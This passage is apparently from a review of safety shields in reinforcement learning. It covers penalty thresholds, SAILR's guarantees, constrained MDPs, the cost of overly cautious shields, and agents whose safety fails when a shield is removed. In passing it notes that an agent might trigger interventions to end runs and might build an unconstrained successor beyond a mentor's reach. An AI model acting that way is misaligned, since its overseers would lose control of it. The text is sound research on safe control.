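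Ending the drive whenever the brake activates would also take away the reward for arriving. If prevented crashes carry no other penalty, this lowers the break-even crash penalty from 2,900 to about 800.

The charge can be far smaller if it applies before chance decides the outcome. The brake activates in about 1.2% of entries into a hazard cell, but a shield with a map of the hazards could charge for every entry:

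| What the agent pays for | Smallest charge that makes it take the detour |
|---|---|
| Actual crashes only | about 2,900 per crash |
| Actual and prevented crashes equally | about 290 for each |
| Every entry into a hazard cell, plus 100 per crash | about 3.4 per entry |

A penalty of 3.4 points is also easier to learn from, because the agent receives it on every attempt instead of losing thousands of points on rare occasions. But the penalty depends on which cells the shield marks as dangerous. If the shield wrongly marks a harmless road as dangerous, the agent learns to avoid that too.

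When a shield prevents every crash, the agent no longer needs a penalty to avoid crashing, but a penalty can still teach it to stop proposing unsafe actions. Without one, the agent may keep proposing them forever. Alshiekh and colleagues see no problem with this as long as the shield stays in place.

Other designers want the agent itself to learn caution. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023), an agent steers a simulated ship behind a filter that looks 25 seconds ahead and corrects dangerous commands. With stationary obstacles, an ordinary agent collided in about 40% of its early runs, while the filtered agent never collided in training and so never received the collision penalty. The filter also waits until the last step at which it can still avoid a collision, so the ship may come very close to an obstacle. The researchers added a penalty proportional to the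 size of each correction so that the agent would not rely on the filter.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, varied the size of such a charge for a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and angle. The charge was a weight multiplied by the squared size of the correction. The returns below leave out the charges and have a maximum of 250:

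| Weight of the charge | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, increasing the weight a thousandfold made almost no difference to safety. The drones broke a limit in 0.22 to 0.23% of training steps because the researchers had softened the limits slightly. They never broke one in the final tests. This matches the calculation for a shield that stops every crash.

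The last column shows what the agents had learned themselves. With a small penalty, they relied on the filter's corrections even to follow the path. With a penalty weight of 10, they flew as well on average without the filter as with it, but still broke some of the limits.

Penalizing agents for a shield's interventions does not always keep them from depending on it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) found that this penalty was the most effective method when exploration had to be safe. But in some experiments, penalized agents still came to depend on the shield and earned noticeably lower returns.

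### Ending the run at the first intervention

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a training algorithm with a safety guarantee. SAILR trains an agent behind a shield and penalizes it when the shield intervenes, so that the agent can later act safely without the shield.

SAILR needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting position, such as braking to a halt. When the agent proposes an action, the shield compares two estimates:

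advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup)

Q(s, a) is the estimated crash probability if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy then takes over. Q(s, backup) is the estimate if the backup policy takes over immediately. Both estimates discount later crashes. If Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, backup) by more than a threshold η, the shield rejects the action and the backup policy takes control.

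Comparing actions with the backup matters most when the backup can no longer prevent a crash. If a crash is certain even with full braking, no action can be worse than braking, so the shield lets the agent try something else. A shield with a fixed limit on the crash probability would reject every action in that situation.

For the learning algorithm, a run ends when the shield intervenes, with a penalty of 1 and no further reward. The training data exclude the backup policy's later steps. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. A real crash only reduces all later rewards to 0, so an intervention is worse for the agent than a crash at the same moment.

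Under this arrangement, the agent's risk tolerance doesn't affect whether it triggers the shield. Wagener and colleagues prove that with any penalty above zero, every optimal policy avoids interventions. The proof requires that wherever the shield rejects one action, it accepts at least one other. The accepted action leads to a return of at least 0, while the rejected one brings a guaranteed loss, so an agent with a perfect estimate of risk has no reason to choose the rejected one.

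This argument only holds if rewards are never negative. A car that loses a point for every step it spends behind a stationary van might trigger an intervention just to end the run. A designer would first have to rescale the rewards so that none are negative.

The guarantee for the finished agent, acting without the shield, is:

crash probability ≤ Q(start, backup) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε

Here σ allows for errors in the estimates Q, and γ is the discount factor. The last term, ε, is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return in the altered task. With perfect estimates, a threshold of zero and perfect learning, the agent is at least as safe as the backup policy.

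The bound weakens quickly under less ideal conditions. With a γ of 0.99, σ and η must total at most 0.0001 to add no more than one percentage point. An agent in this setting can collect at most 100 points, and one that falls short by 1 point has an ε of 1, which makes the bound useless. The last term is ε divided by the intervention penalty, so a tiny penalty is enough for a perfect learner, but a real one needs a larger penalty to keep this term small. With a penalty of 100, the same shortfall adds only one percentage point.

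Wagener and colleagues also show that if the shield sometimes rejects every action, the agent may still choose to enter those situations. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point by entering a dead end where any action triggers an intervention, or earn nothing by staying out. It enters if the discounted penalty is less than 1. With a γ of 0.99 and a dead end 500 steps long, the penalty has to exceed about 150 to keep the agent out, and a longer dead end requires a larger one.

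The SAILR experiments used two simulated robots. One was a point that earned reward for circling quickly but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle, with braking as the backup policy. SAILR broke the limits far less often during training than three methods that learn a constraint along with the task, and it also achieved better final safety and return. One version still performed well when its model had half the robot's true mass.

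The second robot, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. A shield that looked one step ahead prevented every violation in training, but the agents trained with it were consistently unsafe without it, probably because it sometimes left them with no acceptable action. Agents trained with shields that planned 16 steps ahead stayed safe without them.

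The theorem's bound is too loose to explain these good results. The half-cheetah shield with the longer horizon used a threshold of 0.2 and a γ of 0.99, which makes the bound's middle term at least 20, and a limit that high is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The shields also intervened early because Wagener and colleagues counted coming close to a limit as a partial violation. When they counted only actual violations for the point robot, only the version with an accurate model combined high returns with safe training.

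### What experiments have measured

The half-cheetah tests also come closest to measuring how a shield changes the penalty an agent needs. Wagener and colleagues varied the intervention penalty under both kinds of shield. Any non-zero penalty was enough for the agent to learn to be safe with the shield that planned ahead, but the one-step shield required a fairly large one. Under both shields, larger penalties made the trained agents safer and lowered their returns.

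Nobody appears to have measured how the necessary crash penalty changes as a shield lets more or less risk through. The smaller-of-two rule and the rise from 80 to 2,900 follow from the definition of expected return, but experiments have not confirmed them for trained agents.

Most studies vary one setting at a time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the penalty for corrections only with the filter and the penalty for violations only without it. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) varied a bonus for safe behaviour, then fixed it and varied how many candidate actions the shield considered. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5 in the game Snake, but kept the penalty for each blocked action at 100 points. Heck and colleagues put both a reward-driven agent and a cautious one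 behind the same shields, but two levels of caution are too few to locate a break-even point.

A direct test on the driving map would take little compute. Researchers could train agents with penalties from 0 to 10,000 behind brakes of different reliability and record the penalty at which agents switch to the detour for each brake. Agents that learn from few crashes would probably switch at different penalties than the formula predicts.

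### Fear of the unknown, with a mentor in reserve

The agents discussed so far must either have a shield that recognises danger or learn from crashes. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead combines a strong aversion to the unfamiliar with an override that hands control to a trusted mentor, either a human operator or a safe AI policy. The mentor must be able to choose a safe action in each situation, but it doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe.

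Their agent is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and gives simpler programs more weight. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers environments in which the reward can drop to −L, a large negative number. It calculates value as a weighted average of future rewards, so values can range from −L to 1.

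After a long period of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. Suppose its present behaviour earns 0.9 per step, a new plan could earn at most 1, and L is 999. By the formula for the implied risk tolerance, the agent rejects the plan if it sees more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent disaster:

t = (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 999) = 0.0001

If the agent's current behaviour earned only 0.5, its risk tolerance would be five times as high. The "golden handcuffs" in the title refer to the high rewards.

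The override takes effect when even the best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. It is certain to do so once p, the probability of permanent disaster under that plan, reaches 2 / (L + 1), or 0.2% in the example. The agent's own risk aversion is therefore stricter than the override as long as a familiar, high-reward option remains, and the override matters when every option looks dangerous.

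This design avoids the problem that a penalty has no effect when the agent estimates its probability as zero. For any event that has never happened, the agent considers environments that match all its experience so far, and so can't be ruled out, but give a reward of −L forever once the event occurs. These environments get more weight when a shorter program can recognise the event, so simple, unprecedented events look the most threatening to the agent.

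Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent, when acting for itself, will never be the first to cause an event E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant that does not depend on the event. Each additional bit doubles the required L. If K(E) and C add up to 20, an L of about a million is enough, but for a total of 100, L has to be about 10³⁰. Recognising a collision from raw camera images could take far more than 100 bits. The guarantee also fully covers only the event's first occurrence. Once a mentor has caused the event, the agent avoids it less and less as it recurs.

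The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor at random times, so it can learn good strategies it would never have tried. A second theorem shows that the agent performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but a share of steps that shrinks toward zero over time.

That share can approach zero slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule used in the proof, these random handovers alone would still put mentors in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 26% of the time after a billion. Safety overrides add to the mentors' time, but their expected total is finite. With an L of 999 and a one-in-a-million initial weight on the true environment, that total is at most about 1.4 million steps, however long the agent runs.

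The agent also avoids the risk compensation that affected the car with the emergency brake, because it plans as if no mentor would ever step in. A car that planned this way would judge the shortcut by its unprotected crash risk of 13.5%, and with a penalty of 100 it would take the detour. The brake would then add safety without leading the car to take more risk, but the car would give up the 40 points per drive that it could have gained by relying on the brake.

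Ebtekar and Cohen present only theory, and no computer can run the exact agent, though they suggest that neural networks might approximate it. The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may refuse a harmless improvement that no mentor has demonstrated. The safety result assumes that the mentors never cause the catastrophe, even when they take over in a situation that the agent created. The agent might also build a successor without these constraints, and a mentor who takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

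## How much reward does a safety guarantee cost?

A safety limit rules out some policies, so it can lower the best achievable return but never raise it. The cost of the limit is the size of that drop:

cost = best average return of any policy − best average return of a policy that meets the limit

On the large driving map of Löhr and colleagues, the agent's average reward is 169.4 on the shortcut and 164 on the detour. A rule that allows no crashes leaves only the detour, which reduces the reward by 5.4 points per drive, or about 3%. On their small map, the agent loses 6.4 of 20.4 points under the same rule, almost a third, because the detour there is more than three times as long as the direct road.

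How much the rule lowers the return depends on the crash penalty already in the reward. Without the penalty of 40, the shortcut on the large map would return 174.8, and the rule would lower the return by 10.8 points. With a penalty of 100, the detour is the best policy anyway, so the rule doesn't lower the return. A designer who sets the penalty far below the real harm of a crash will therefore overestimate the loss from guaranteeing safety.

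### The price of risk

A designer can also choose a limit between no crashes and no restriction. With two routes to choose from, the best policy takes the shortcut as often as the limit permits:

| Limit on crash probability | Drives on the shortcut | Best average return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 164.0 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 7% | 164.4 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 37% | 166.0 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 74% | 168.0 | 1.4 |
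| 13.5% or more | 100% | 169.4 | 0 |

A graph of these returns shows the safety-reward frontier, which no policy can exceed. Here the frontier rises in a straight line up to 13.5%. With more routes it can bend, so that the first bit of permitted risk adds the most return. Suppose a gap in the hazard belt offered a third route with a 2% crash risk and an average return of 167. Each of the first two percentage points of permitted risk would add 1.5 points of return, and each one after that would add only about 0.2. Tightening the limit from 2% to zero would then lower the average return more than introducing the 2% limit did.

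Researchers write such problems as constrained MDPs. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, describes these as MDPs with several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict what policies may do. On the driving map, the second function counts crashes. For a crash limit d, the task is to maximise the average return while keeping q at or below d. A common method combines the two in one score:

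score = average return − μ × (q − d)

The number μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, works like an addition to the crash penalty. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets it as the price of violating the limit. At its best value, μ is also what economists call a shadow price, which is how much the best return would rise if the limit were relaxed by one unit. On the large map, the shortcut gains 5.4 points for a crash probability of 0.135, so the shadow price is 40 points per unit of crash probability, or 0.4 per percentage point. Adding 40 to the original penalty of 40 gives the break-even penalty of 80. The sum must equal the break-even penalty because a mixture of routes can be optimal only if the combined score rates both routes equally.

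If some policy's crash risk is strictly below the limit, a proof in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) implies that the return gained per unit of allowed risk is at most the return that policy gives up, divided by its safety margin. With a 5% limit, the detour returns 2 points less than the best mixture and has a margin of 0.05, so the bound is 40, which is also the exact rate. The proof also shows that a policy one percentage point over the limit can return at most 0.4 points more than the best mixture. With a limit of zero, no policy has a margin, so the proof gives no finite bound.

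An agent usually has to learn the penalty weight μ along with the task. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the usual procedure, which raises μ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers μ while the agent stays below it.

Suppose μ starts at 0, the limit is 5%, and the agent always takes the route with the higher score. It takes the shortcut and crashes in 13.5% of drives, so μ rises. Once μ passes 40, the agent switches to the detour and stops crashing, so μ falls until the agent switches back. μ rises in proportion to the 8.5 percentage points by which the shortcut exceeds the limit, and falls in proportion to the 5 points by which the detour stays under it, so the agent takes the shortcut in about 37% of drives. Averaged over training, its crash rate meets the limit. But if the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, that policy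 crashes either in 13.5% of drives or never.

### Taking the dangerous road at random

The best policy under a 5% limit makes a random choice before each drive, as is typical of constrained problems. One limit is enough to make randomness useful, although the survey explains it as a way to satisfy several limits at once. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites the general result that with a single constraint, some mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal.

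Some researchers object to policies of this kind. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) objects that a limit on average damage, unlike a hard limit on each run, permits very bad individual runs. In its example, the best policy under an average limit of 5 units takes a damaging action with probability 5/6. If a run ends the first time the agent does not take that action, about one run in six has no damage and about one in fifteen has 15 units or more.

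This second objection is weaker when a crash ends the drive. Each drive can then have at most one crash, so 1,000 independent drives under the mixture produce about 50 crashes, with the same variation as 1,000 drives on a road with a steady 5% risk. Before the random choice, every passenger faces the same 5% risk.

Once the random choice is made, 37 passengers in 100 face a 13.5% risk although a safe road is open, and they save 45 steps if they arrive. A passenger who saw the result could reasonably object. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this by requiring a deterministic policy, which is also easier to explain, and by applying the limit in every state. A 5% limit applied this way rules out the shortcut, so the lost reward rises from 3.4 points to 5.4.

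If each crash is a disaster, 5% is the wrong limit, whether or not the car chooses at random. With a limit of one crash in a million drives, the mixture would take the shortcut about once in 135,000 drives and gain 0.00004 points per drive. A designer with a strict limit therefore loses almost no reward on this map by forbidding random choices. Mixing gains more reward when the limit is lenient, and it is also easier to defend then because the designer has already judged the crashes tolerable.

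Forbidding randomness makes planning harder. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for most common kinds of limit, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The paper gives an efficient method to find nearly optimal ones. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an approximation method for a broad class of limits, including limits that must hold on average, with a given probability or on every run.

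### The cost of a needlessly cautious shield

A shield can reduce reward by more than the risk limit requires. Suppose a designer accepts a 5% crash risk but installs a shield that blocks every hazard cell. The car loses 5.4 points per drive, 3.4 because of the limit and 2 because the shield is stricter than the limit. If the shield also blocked the 136-step detour by mistake and left only a safe one of 156 steps, the car would lose another 20 points. No learning algorithm could avoid losing the 3.4 points while meeting the limit, but a better shield would recover the rest.

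Separating the two losses of reward requires knowing the best policy that meets the limit, which is rarely possible outside small models. Experiments therefore compare shields with one another or with no shield. In the windy drone task from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the unshielded agent took the shortest route, through the narrow gap between buildings. With a zero-risk shield, the drone took a longer route and earned less reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% collision risk over the next 20 steps still let it through the gap but kept it slightly further from the walls, so the detour and the lost reward came from requiring zero risk.

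Two safety devices together can also be more cautious than either alone. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, tested this in a simulated car park where a reinforcement learning agent follows a planned path among pedestrians. The shield calculates the chance of avoiding a collision after each pedal command. It allows a command if that chance is at least a set fraction of the best chance available. The alternative is an ordinary emergency brake that reacts to the expected time to collision. Cano Córdoba ran 20 arrangements of pedestrians for 20 seconds each, with the brake, the shield or both:

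| Average over 20 scenes | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake active | 19% of the time | 8% of the time | not applicable |
| Use of the brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Distance to goal | 13.2 m | 14.2 m | 12.8 m |
| Jerk (change in acceleration) | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |

With the shield alone, the car braked less and did so more gently, and it stayed slightly closer to its goal. With both devices, it braked most and stayed furthest from the goal, and Cano Córdoba suggests that the combination may be overly conservative. These differences are small compared with the variation between scenes (the standard deviation of the distance to the goal is about 5 metres, for example), so 20 scenes are too few to establish the ranking.

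The thesis doesn't report the agent's reward, so distance to the goal is the closest substitute. It also leaves out collision counts, on the grounds that each scene was designed so that a safety device had to prevent a collision. Every run used at least one of the two safety devices, so the experiment can't show how much either one reduces reward. The shield probably reduces it more than necessary because it can change only the throttle and brake. Cano Córdoba notes that a gentle turn would sometimes avoid a pedestrian more efficiently.

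### Why agents often earn more behind a shield

In the drone task, the agents behind the 3% and 5% shields learned faster than the unshielded agent and ended with a higher reward. The definition of cost compares the best possible policies, but an unshielded agent may never learn the best one, so a shielded agent can get more reward in an experiment.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, 2022) studied this in six small tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The shield lists every state the agent could be in, given what the agent has seen and done. It allows an action only if, from every state on the list, the agent can still avoid disaster and reach the goal. Like other no-crash shields, it needs no probabilities.

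In the task called Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move will take it. It loses 1 point per step and 1,000 for hitting a trap, and gains 1,000 for reaching the exit. An untrained agent, which moves at random, hits a trap after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it can't hit a trap and reaches the exit after about 47 steps. Without the shield, about 95% of random runs end with a large loss, so an untrained agent would reach the exit at most about 50 times in 1,000 runs. With the shield, it gets the exit reward in nearly every run and can learn from it.

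Crashes therefore waste training because they end runs early and teach the agent only what to avoid. In another task, Avoid, the agent has to cross a grid patrolled by robots, and the best possible return is 991. Without the shield or the list of possible states, it learned to hide in a corner for the whole run and got a return of −100.

Carr and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from the shield's information or from having actions blocked. They gave an unshielded agent lists of the possible states and the actions the shield would allow, but let it choose any action. In Obstacle, it still did worse than a shielded agent that received only the basic observations. When the agent could see everything, their main learning algorithm, REINFORCE, quickly found the best policy in all six tasks even without a shield. The gain in reward thus depended on how hard the task was to learn. Two of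 the five algorithms, both based on deep Q-networks, struggled to converge even with the shield.

One decision in Obstacle shows what the shield prevents. An unshielded agent estimated that going south was worth 784 points and going west, the next best move, was worth 733. Going south led towards a trap from some of the cells the agent might have been in, but it went south twice and crashed.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares shields of different strictness in MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds. In the slippery task, the agent has to reach a goal beside lava. The researchers trained some agents without a shield and others with a shield that set a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001 on the risk of each action, and averaged five runs per setting. With either shield, the agents fell into the lava only a few times and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded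 agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. The paper graphs these results but gives no counts.

This task can't show much of a trade-off between safety and reward. Extra steps carry no penalty, so a longer, safer path earns the same reward, apart from any discounting. Even the stricter threshold should therefore reduce the reward very little.

In the MiniGrid task with the patrolling opponent, each step reduces the reward by 0.01. A detour of 20 extra steps would reduce it by 0.2, while getting caught lowers the final reward from 1 to −1, so the implied risk tolerance is about 10%. The shielded agents soon reached the goal reliably. The unshielded agents kept getting caught and earned little reward, which suggests that they had failed to learn how to escape, not that they were accepting the risk to save steps.

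Shields don't always help learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a restrictive shield can hinder exploration, and that experiencing unsafe states can help an agent understand its task.

### When the shield gains little or loses

In Evade, another of Carr and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. It can see only two cells in each direction, but it can give up a move to scan the whole grid. The shield barely improved performance. It seldom blocked anything, and when it did, the agent usually had an equally good alternative. Many of the blocked actions had only a very low probability of causing a collision, so unshielded agents that took them were rarely caught. Carr and colleagues note that blocking such actions could in principle lower the reward.

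The shield also doesn't guide the agent towards the goal. A random agent reached the door in about 1% of runs without the shield and in 8% with it, so even shielded agents needed many runs before they earned any reward.

The shield clearly reduced reward in short runs of Refuel, where a rover with uncertain movements has to cross a grid without running out of energy. Whenever the rover might get too far from a charging station, the shield makes it turn back and recharge, so it may need several attempts to get across. When the researchers allowed only very short runs, the shielded agent never reached the goal. The unshielded agent risked an empty battery and in many runs arrived in under 13 steps. The difference disappeared as the researchers allowed longer runs.

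The unshielded agent took the risk because of how the task is rewarded. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, while an empty battery ends the run without a penalty. If the safe policy can't arrive in time, it earns 0, the same as running out of energy. The implied risk tolerance is then 100%, because any chance of reaching the goal gives a higher expected reward than the safe policy.

A deadline has the same effect on the large driving map. If every drive had to end after 120 steps, the 136-step detour would end before reaching the target and return −120. The no-crash rule would then reduce the reward by about 289 points instead of 5.4, and the shadow price would rise from 40 to about 2,150. A shadow price that high may be a reason to extend the deadline before relaxing the safety limit.

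### What agents keep from shielded training

Carr and colleagues also trained agents behind a shield for 1,000 runs and then removed it, either at once or by applying it less and less often. During the gradual removal, the agent occasionally experiences the consequences of actions the shield used to block. The table shows how many of 5,000 runs broke the safety rule, averaged over the six tasks:

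| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The paper's abstract states that agents remain safe after training with a shield. The results nearly support this when the shield was removed gradually. When it was removed suddenly, the agents still had about half as many violations as agents that never had a shield.

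Both groups kept earning more than agents trained without a shield, because they had already experienced the reward for reaching the goal. Agents whose shield was removed gradually earned about as much as agents that kept it. If a shield is stricter than necessary, a designer could therefore use it early in training and then phase it out, provided the remaining violations are tolerable.

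## What happens when the shield is removed or its model is wrong?

Designers can remove a shield because it is too strict, or an agent can lose it when a sensor fails. Carr and colleagues removed theirs with few violations by phasing it out. In the game Snake, however, agents trained with a shield collided more often after losing it than agents trained without one.

### Snake with and without a shield

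In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake against a previously trained agent. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If the snakes' heads collide, the game is a tie.

While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the lowest achievable collision probability over the next 15 steps for each exit from the next crossing. It blocks every exit whose probability is above a threshold λ, but if no exit is below λ, it leaves only the safest one open. Computing a table for every possible position in advance took about six hours in a comparable maze, and calculating during play avoids this. But the calculation has no guaranteed maximum time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend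 the method only where the agent can wait for the result.

The simplest agent considered only the distance to the next apple. With the shield on, it never lost a training game to a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 shielded games, while an agent that trained without the shield and got it only for the test won 54. Adding the shield after training also gave worse results in the car-following task of Brorholt and colleagues.

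The main experiments used neural networks and two reward schemes. A conservative agent received 30 points per apple, 100 for winning by eating apples, and −100 for a loss or a tie. A reckless agent received 10 per apple, 100 for any win, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss, so it had a reason to get close to the other snake and cut it off. Each agent trained for 270,000 steps in four versions:

- without a shield;
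- with a shield that blocked exits with a collision risk above 0.01;
- with the same shield and a reward of −100 for every blocked exit;
- with a threshold of 0.5 and a reward of −100 for every blocked exit.

The agent received the −100 penalty for each blocked exit at a crossing, even if it had not tried to take that exit. During training, all the shielded versions earned more reward than the unshielded one.

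Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and ran 1,000 games without a shield. The order reversed in these games, and the agents trained without a shield earned more and had fewer collisions under both reward schemes. For the conservative agent, the −100 penalty clearly reduced collisions when the threshold was 0.01, but not when it was 0.5.

After training, the reckless agents played another 1,000 games in each condition. The shield in these tests had a threshold of 0.01 and prevented every loss by collision.

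| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Average reward | Wins with a shield | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 78.1 | 913 | 96.0 |
| λ = 0.01 | 698 | 39.1 | 906 | 93.3 |
| λ = 0.01, −100 per blocked exit | 776 | 60.3 | 919 | 97.5 |
| λ = 0.5, −100 per blocked exit | 741 | 45.1 | 925 | 96.9 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed about equally well, differing by no more than the 25 or so wins in 1,000 games that chance can produce. With it off, the agent trained behind the plain shield had 302 games without a win, compared with 130 for the agent trained without a shield.

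Unlike the simplest Snake agent and the car, the reckless agent that trained without a shield was at no disadvantage when it received one later. If collisions in training are harmless, a designer could therefore leave the shield off until deployment and get an agent that copes better when the shield fails. Whether this reduces performance depends on the task, so the designer would have to test training both with and without the shield.

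### Why the agents had not learned the danger

If a shield always blocks a dangerous action, the agent never experiences the outcome, so its estimate for that action depends on how it fills gaps in its experience.

Suppose the car on the large driving map trains with a crash penalty of 44,700 behind a shield that blocks every hazard cell. It never crashes, so the penalty doesn't affect any of its value estimates. If the car keeps these estimates in a table that starts at 0, the estimate for entering the hazard belt stays at 0, and the car takes the detour even after the shield is removed. If the table starts at 300, a common way to encourage exploration, the car drives straight into the belt once the shield is gone. A neural network would extrapolate from the cells the car has visited, where being closer to the target was worth more. It might well estimate the shortcut's value at about 209,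 the return of a drive without a crash. The car would then crash in 13.5% of drives, the same as if there were no penalty.

The penalty of −100 for each blocked exit was meant to supply the missing signal, but it helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early. It applied to turns that might lead to a collision several steps later rather than to the moves that immediately caused one, which may have made it harder for the agent to learn what the actual danger was. Another likely reason is that the shield kept the agent out of the positions that follow a mistake, so after one risky turn without the shield, the agent is in a situation it has hardly ever practised.

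Penalizing the agent when the filter intervened worked better in drone tests by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. They don't consider dependence on the filter a problem if it stays in place during use. Könighofer and colleagues also conclude that an agent trained with a shield needs one during use.

### Why phasing out the shield worked elsewhere

Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after they lost the shield, whereas the Snake agents could use only what they had learned with it. This difference probably matters most. After a sudden removal, Carr and colleagues' agents broke the safety rule in 47% of their remaining training runs, so they too were unsafe at first and improved only with further practice. Gradual removal let them practice while the shield still blocked most dangerous actions.

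The unshielded agents used for comparison also differed greatly between the two studies. Carr and colleagues' unshielded agents had rare rewards and a partial view, and often failed to learn the task, so a shielded agent could compare well with them even with gaps in its knowledge. The Snake agents earned points for every apple and received the positions of both snakes, and the unshielded reckless agent won 87% of its games.

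The learning algorithms also differed. The Snake agents used a deep Q-network, which performed poorly in Carr and colleagues' tasks even with a shield. Könighofer and colleagues did not try phasing out the shield in Snake. Doing so would show how much of the disagreement comes from the way the shield was removed.

### A shield built from too few observations

A shield that stays in place can still fail if its model has the wrong probabilities. Designers rarely know the true probabilities, so they may estimate them by counting outcomes in recorded data. The shield then has the same problem with rare events as the agent, because a hazard with no recorded crash gets an estimated probability of zero.

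Suppose the records for the large driving map contain eight entries into each hazard cell. A straight line of twelve cells through the belt then has no recorded crash with probability 0.988⁹⁶, or about 31%. The belt is about 27 cells wide on average, so at least one such line almost certainly has no recorded crash. Even a shield that tolerates no risk would let the car follow that line, although the true crash probability is 13.5%. An agent that learned from the same records would choose it too, much as the tail agent of Löhr and colleagues drove into the belt when it had few observations of it.

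### Planning for the worst plausible probability

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimated probability with a range. Suppose the data contain N entries into a hazard cell without a crash. The range for the crash probability then runs from 0 to

1 − (τ/2)^(1/N) ≈ ln(2/τ) / N

where τ is the accepted chance that this range misses the true value. The chances of a miss add up over all the ranges. For 95% confidence in all 329 hazard cells at once, τ is 0.05/329 and the upper end is about 9.5/N. This is roughly three times the 3/n from the rule of thumb for a single clean record.

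The shield then treats the task as a game against an opponent that picks the worst probabilities within the ranges. The risk budget works as before, except that the budgets after a move must average no more than the current budget even under the opponent's probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows keeps the crash probability within the limit, in training and in use. The shield also allows every policy that is safe for all probabilities within the ranges, apart from a small loss if the computer only approximates the lowest achievable risks.

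The 95% confidence means that if many designers each collected a dataset, at least 95% of them would get ranges that all contain the truth. For the others, the theorem sets no limit on crashes. With a crash limit of 5% per drive, the chance of a crash could therefore be as high as 9.75% once unlucky datasets are included. Reducing the chance that a range will miss the truth from 5% to one in a million only raises the upper end for a clean record from 9.5/N to about 20/N.

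The price is caution, which can be estimated for the large driving map. Suppose the limit is 5%, the detour is known to be safe, and the recorded crash rate in every hazard cell is as close as possible to the true 1.2%. The car takes the shortcut as often as the worst case permits:

| Entries per hazard cell | Worst-case risk of the shortcut | Drives on the shortcut | True crash rate | Average return |
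|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77% | 7% | 0.9% | 164.4 |
| 1,000 | 32% | 16% | 2.1% | 164.9 |
| 10,000 | 18% | 27% | 3.7% | 165.5 |
| Exact probabilities known | 13.5% | 37% | 5.0% | 166.0 |

Even with 10,000 entries per cell, the car uses only about three quarters of the risk the designer allows. It loses little return here because the shortcut is worth only slightly more than the detour.

The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. A shield built from simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields met it in every test. Their rewards were lower with little data and approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities as the data increased. In a slippery version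 of Pac-Man, the probability ranges estimated from small samples were so wide that no policy met the required safety level in the worst case, so the researchers could not build a robust shield.

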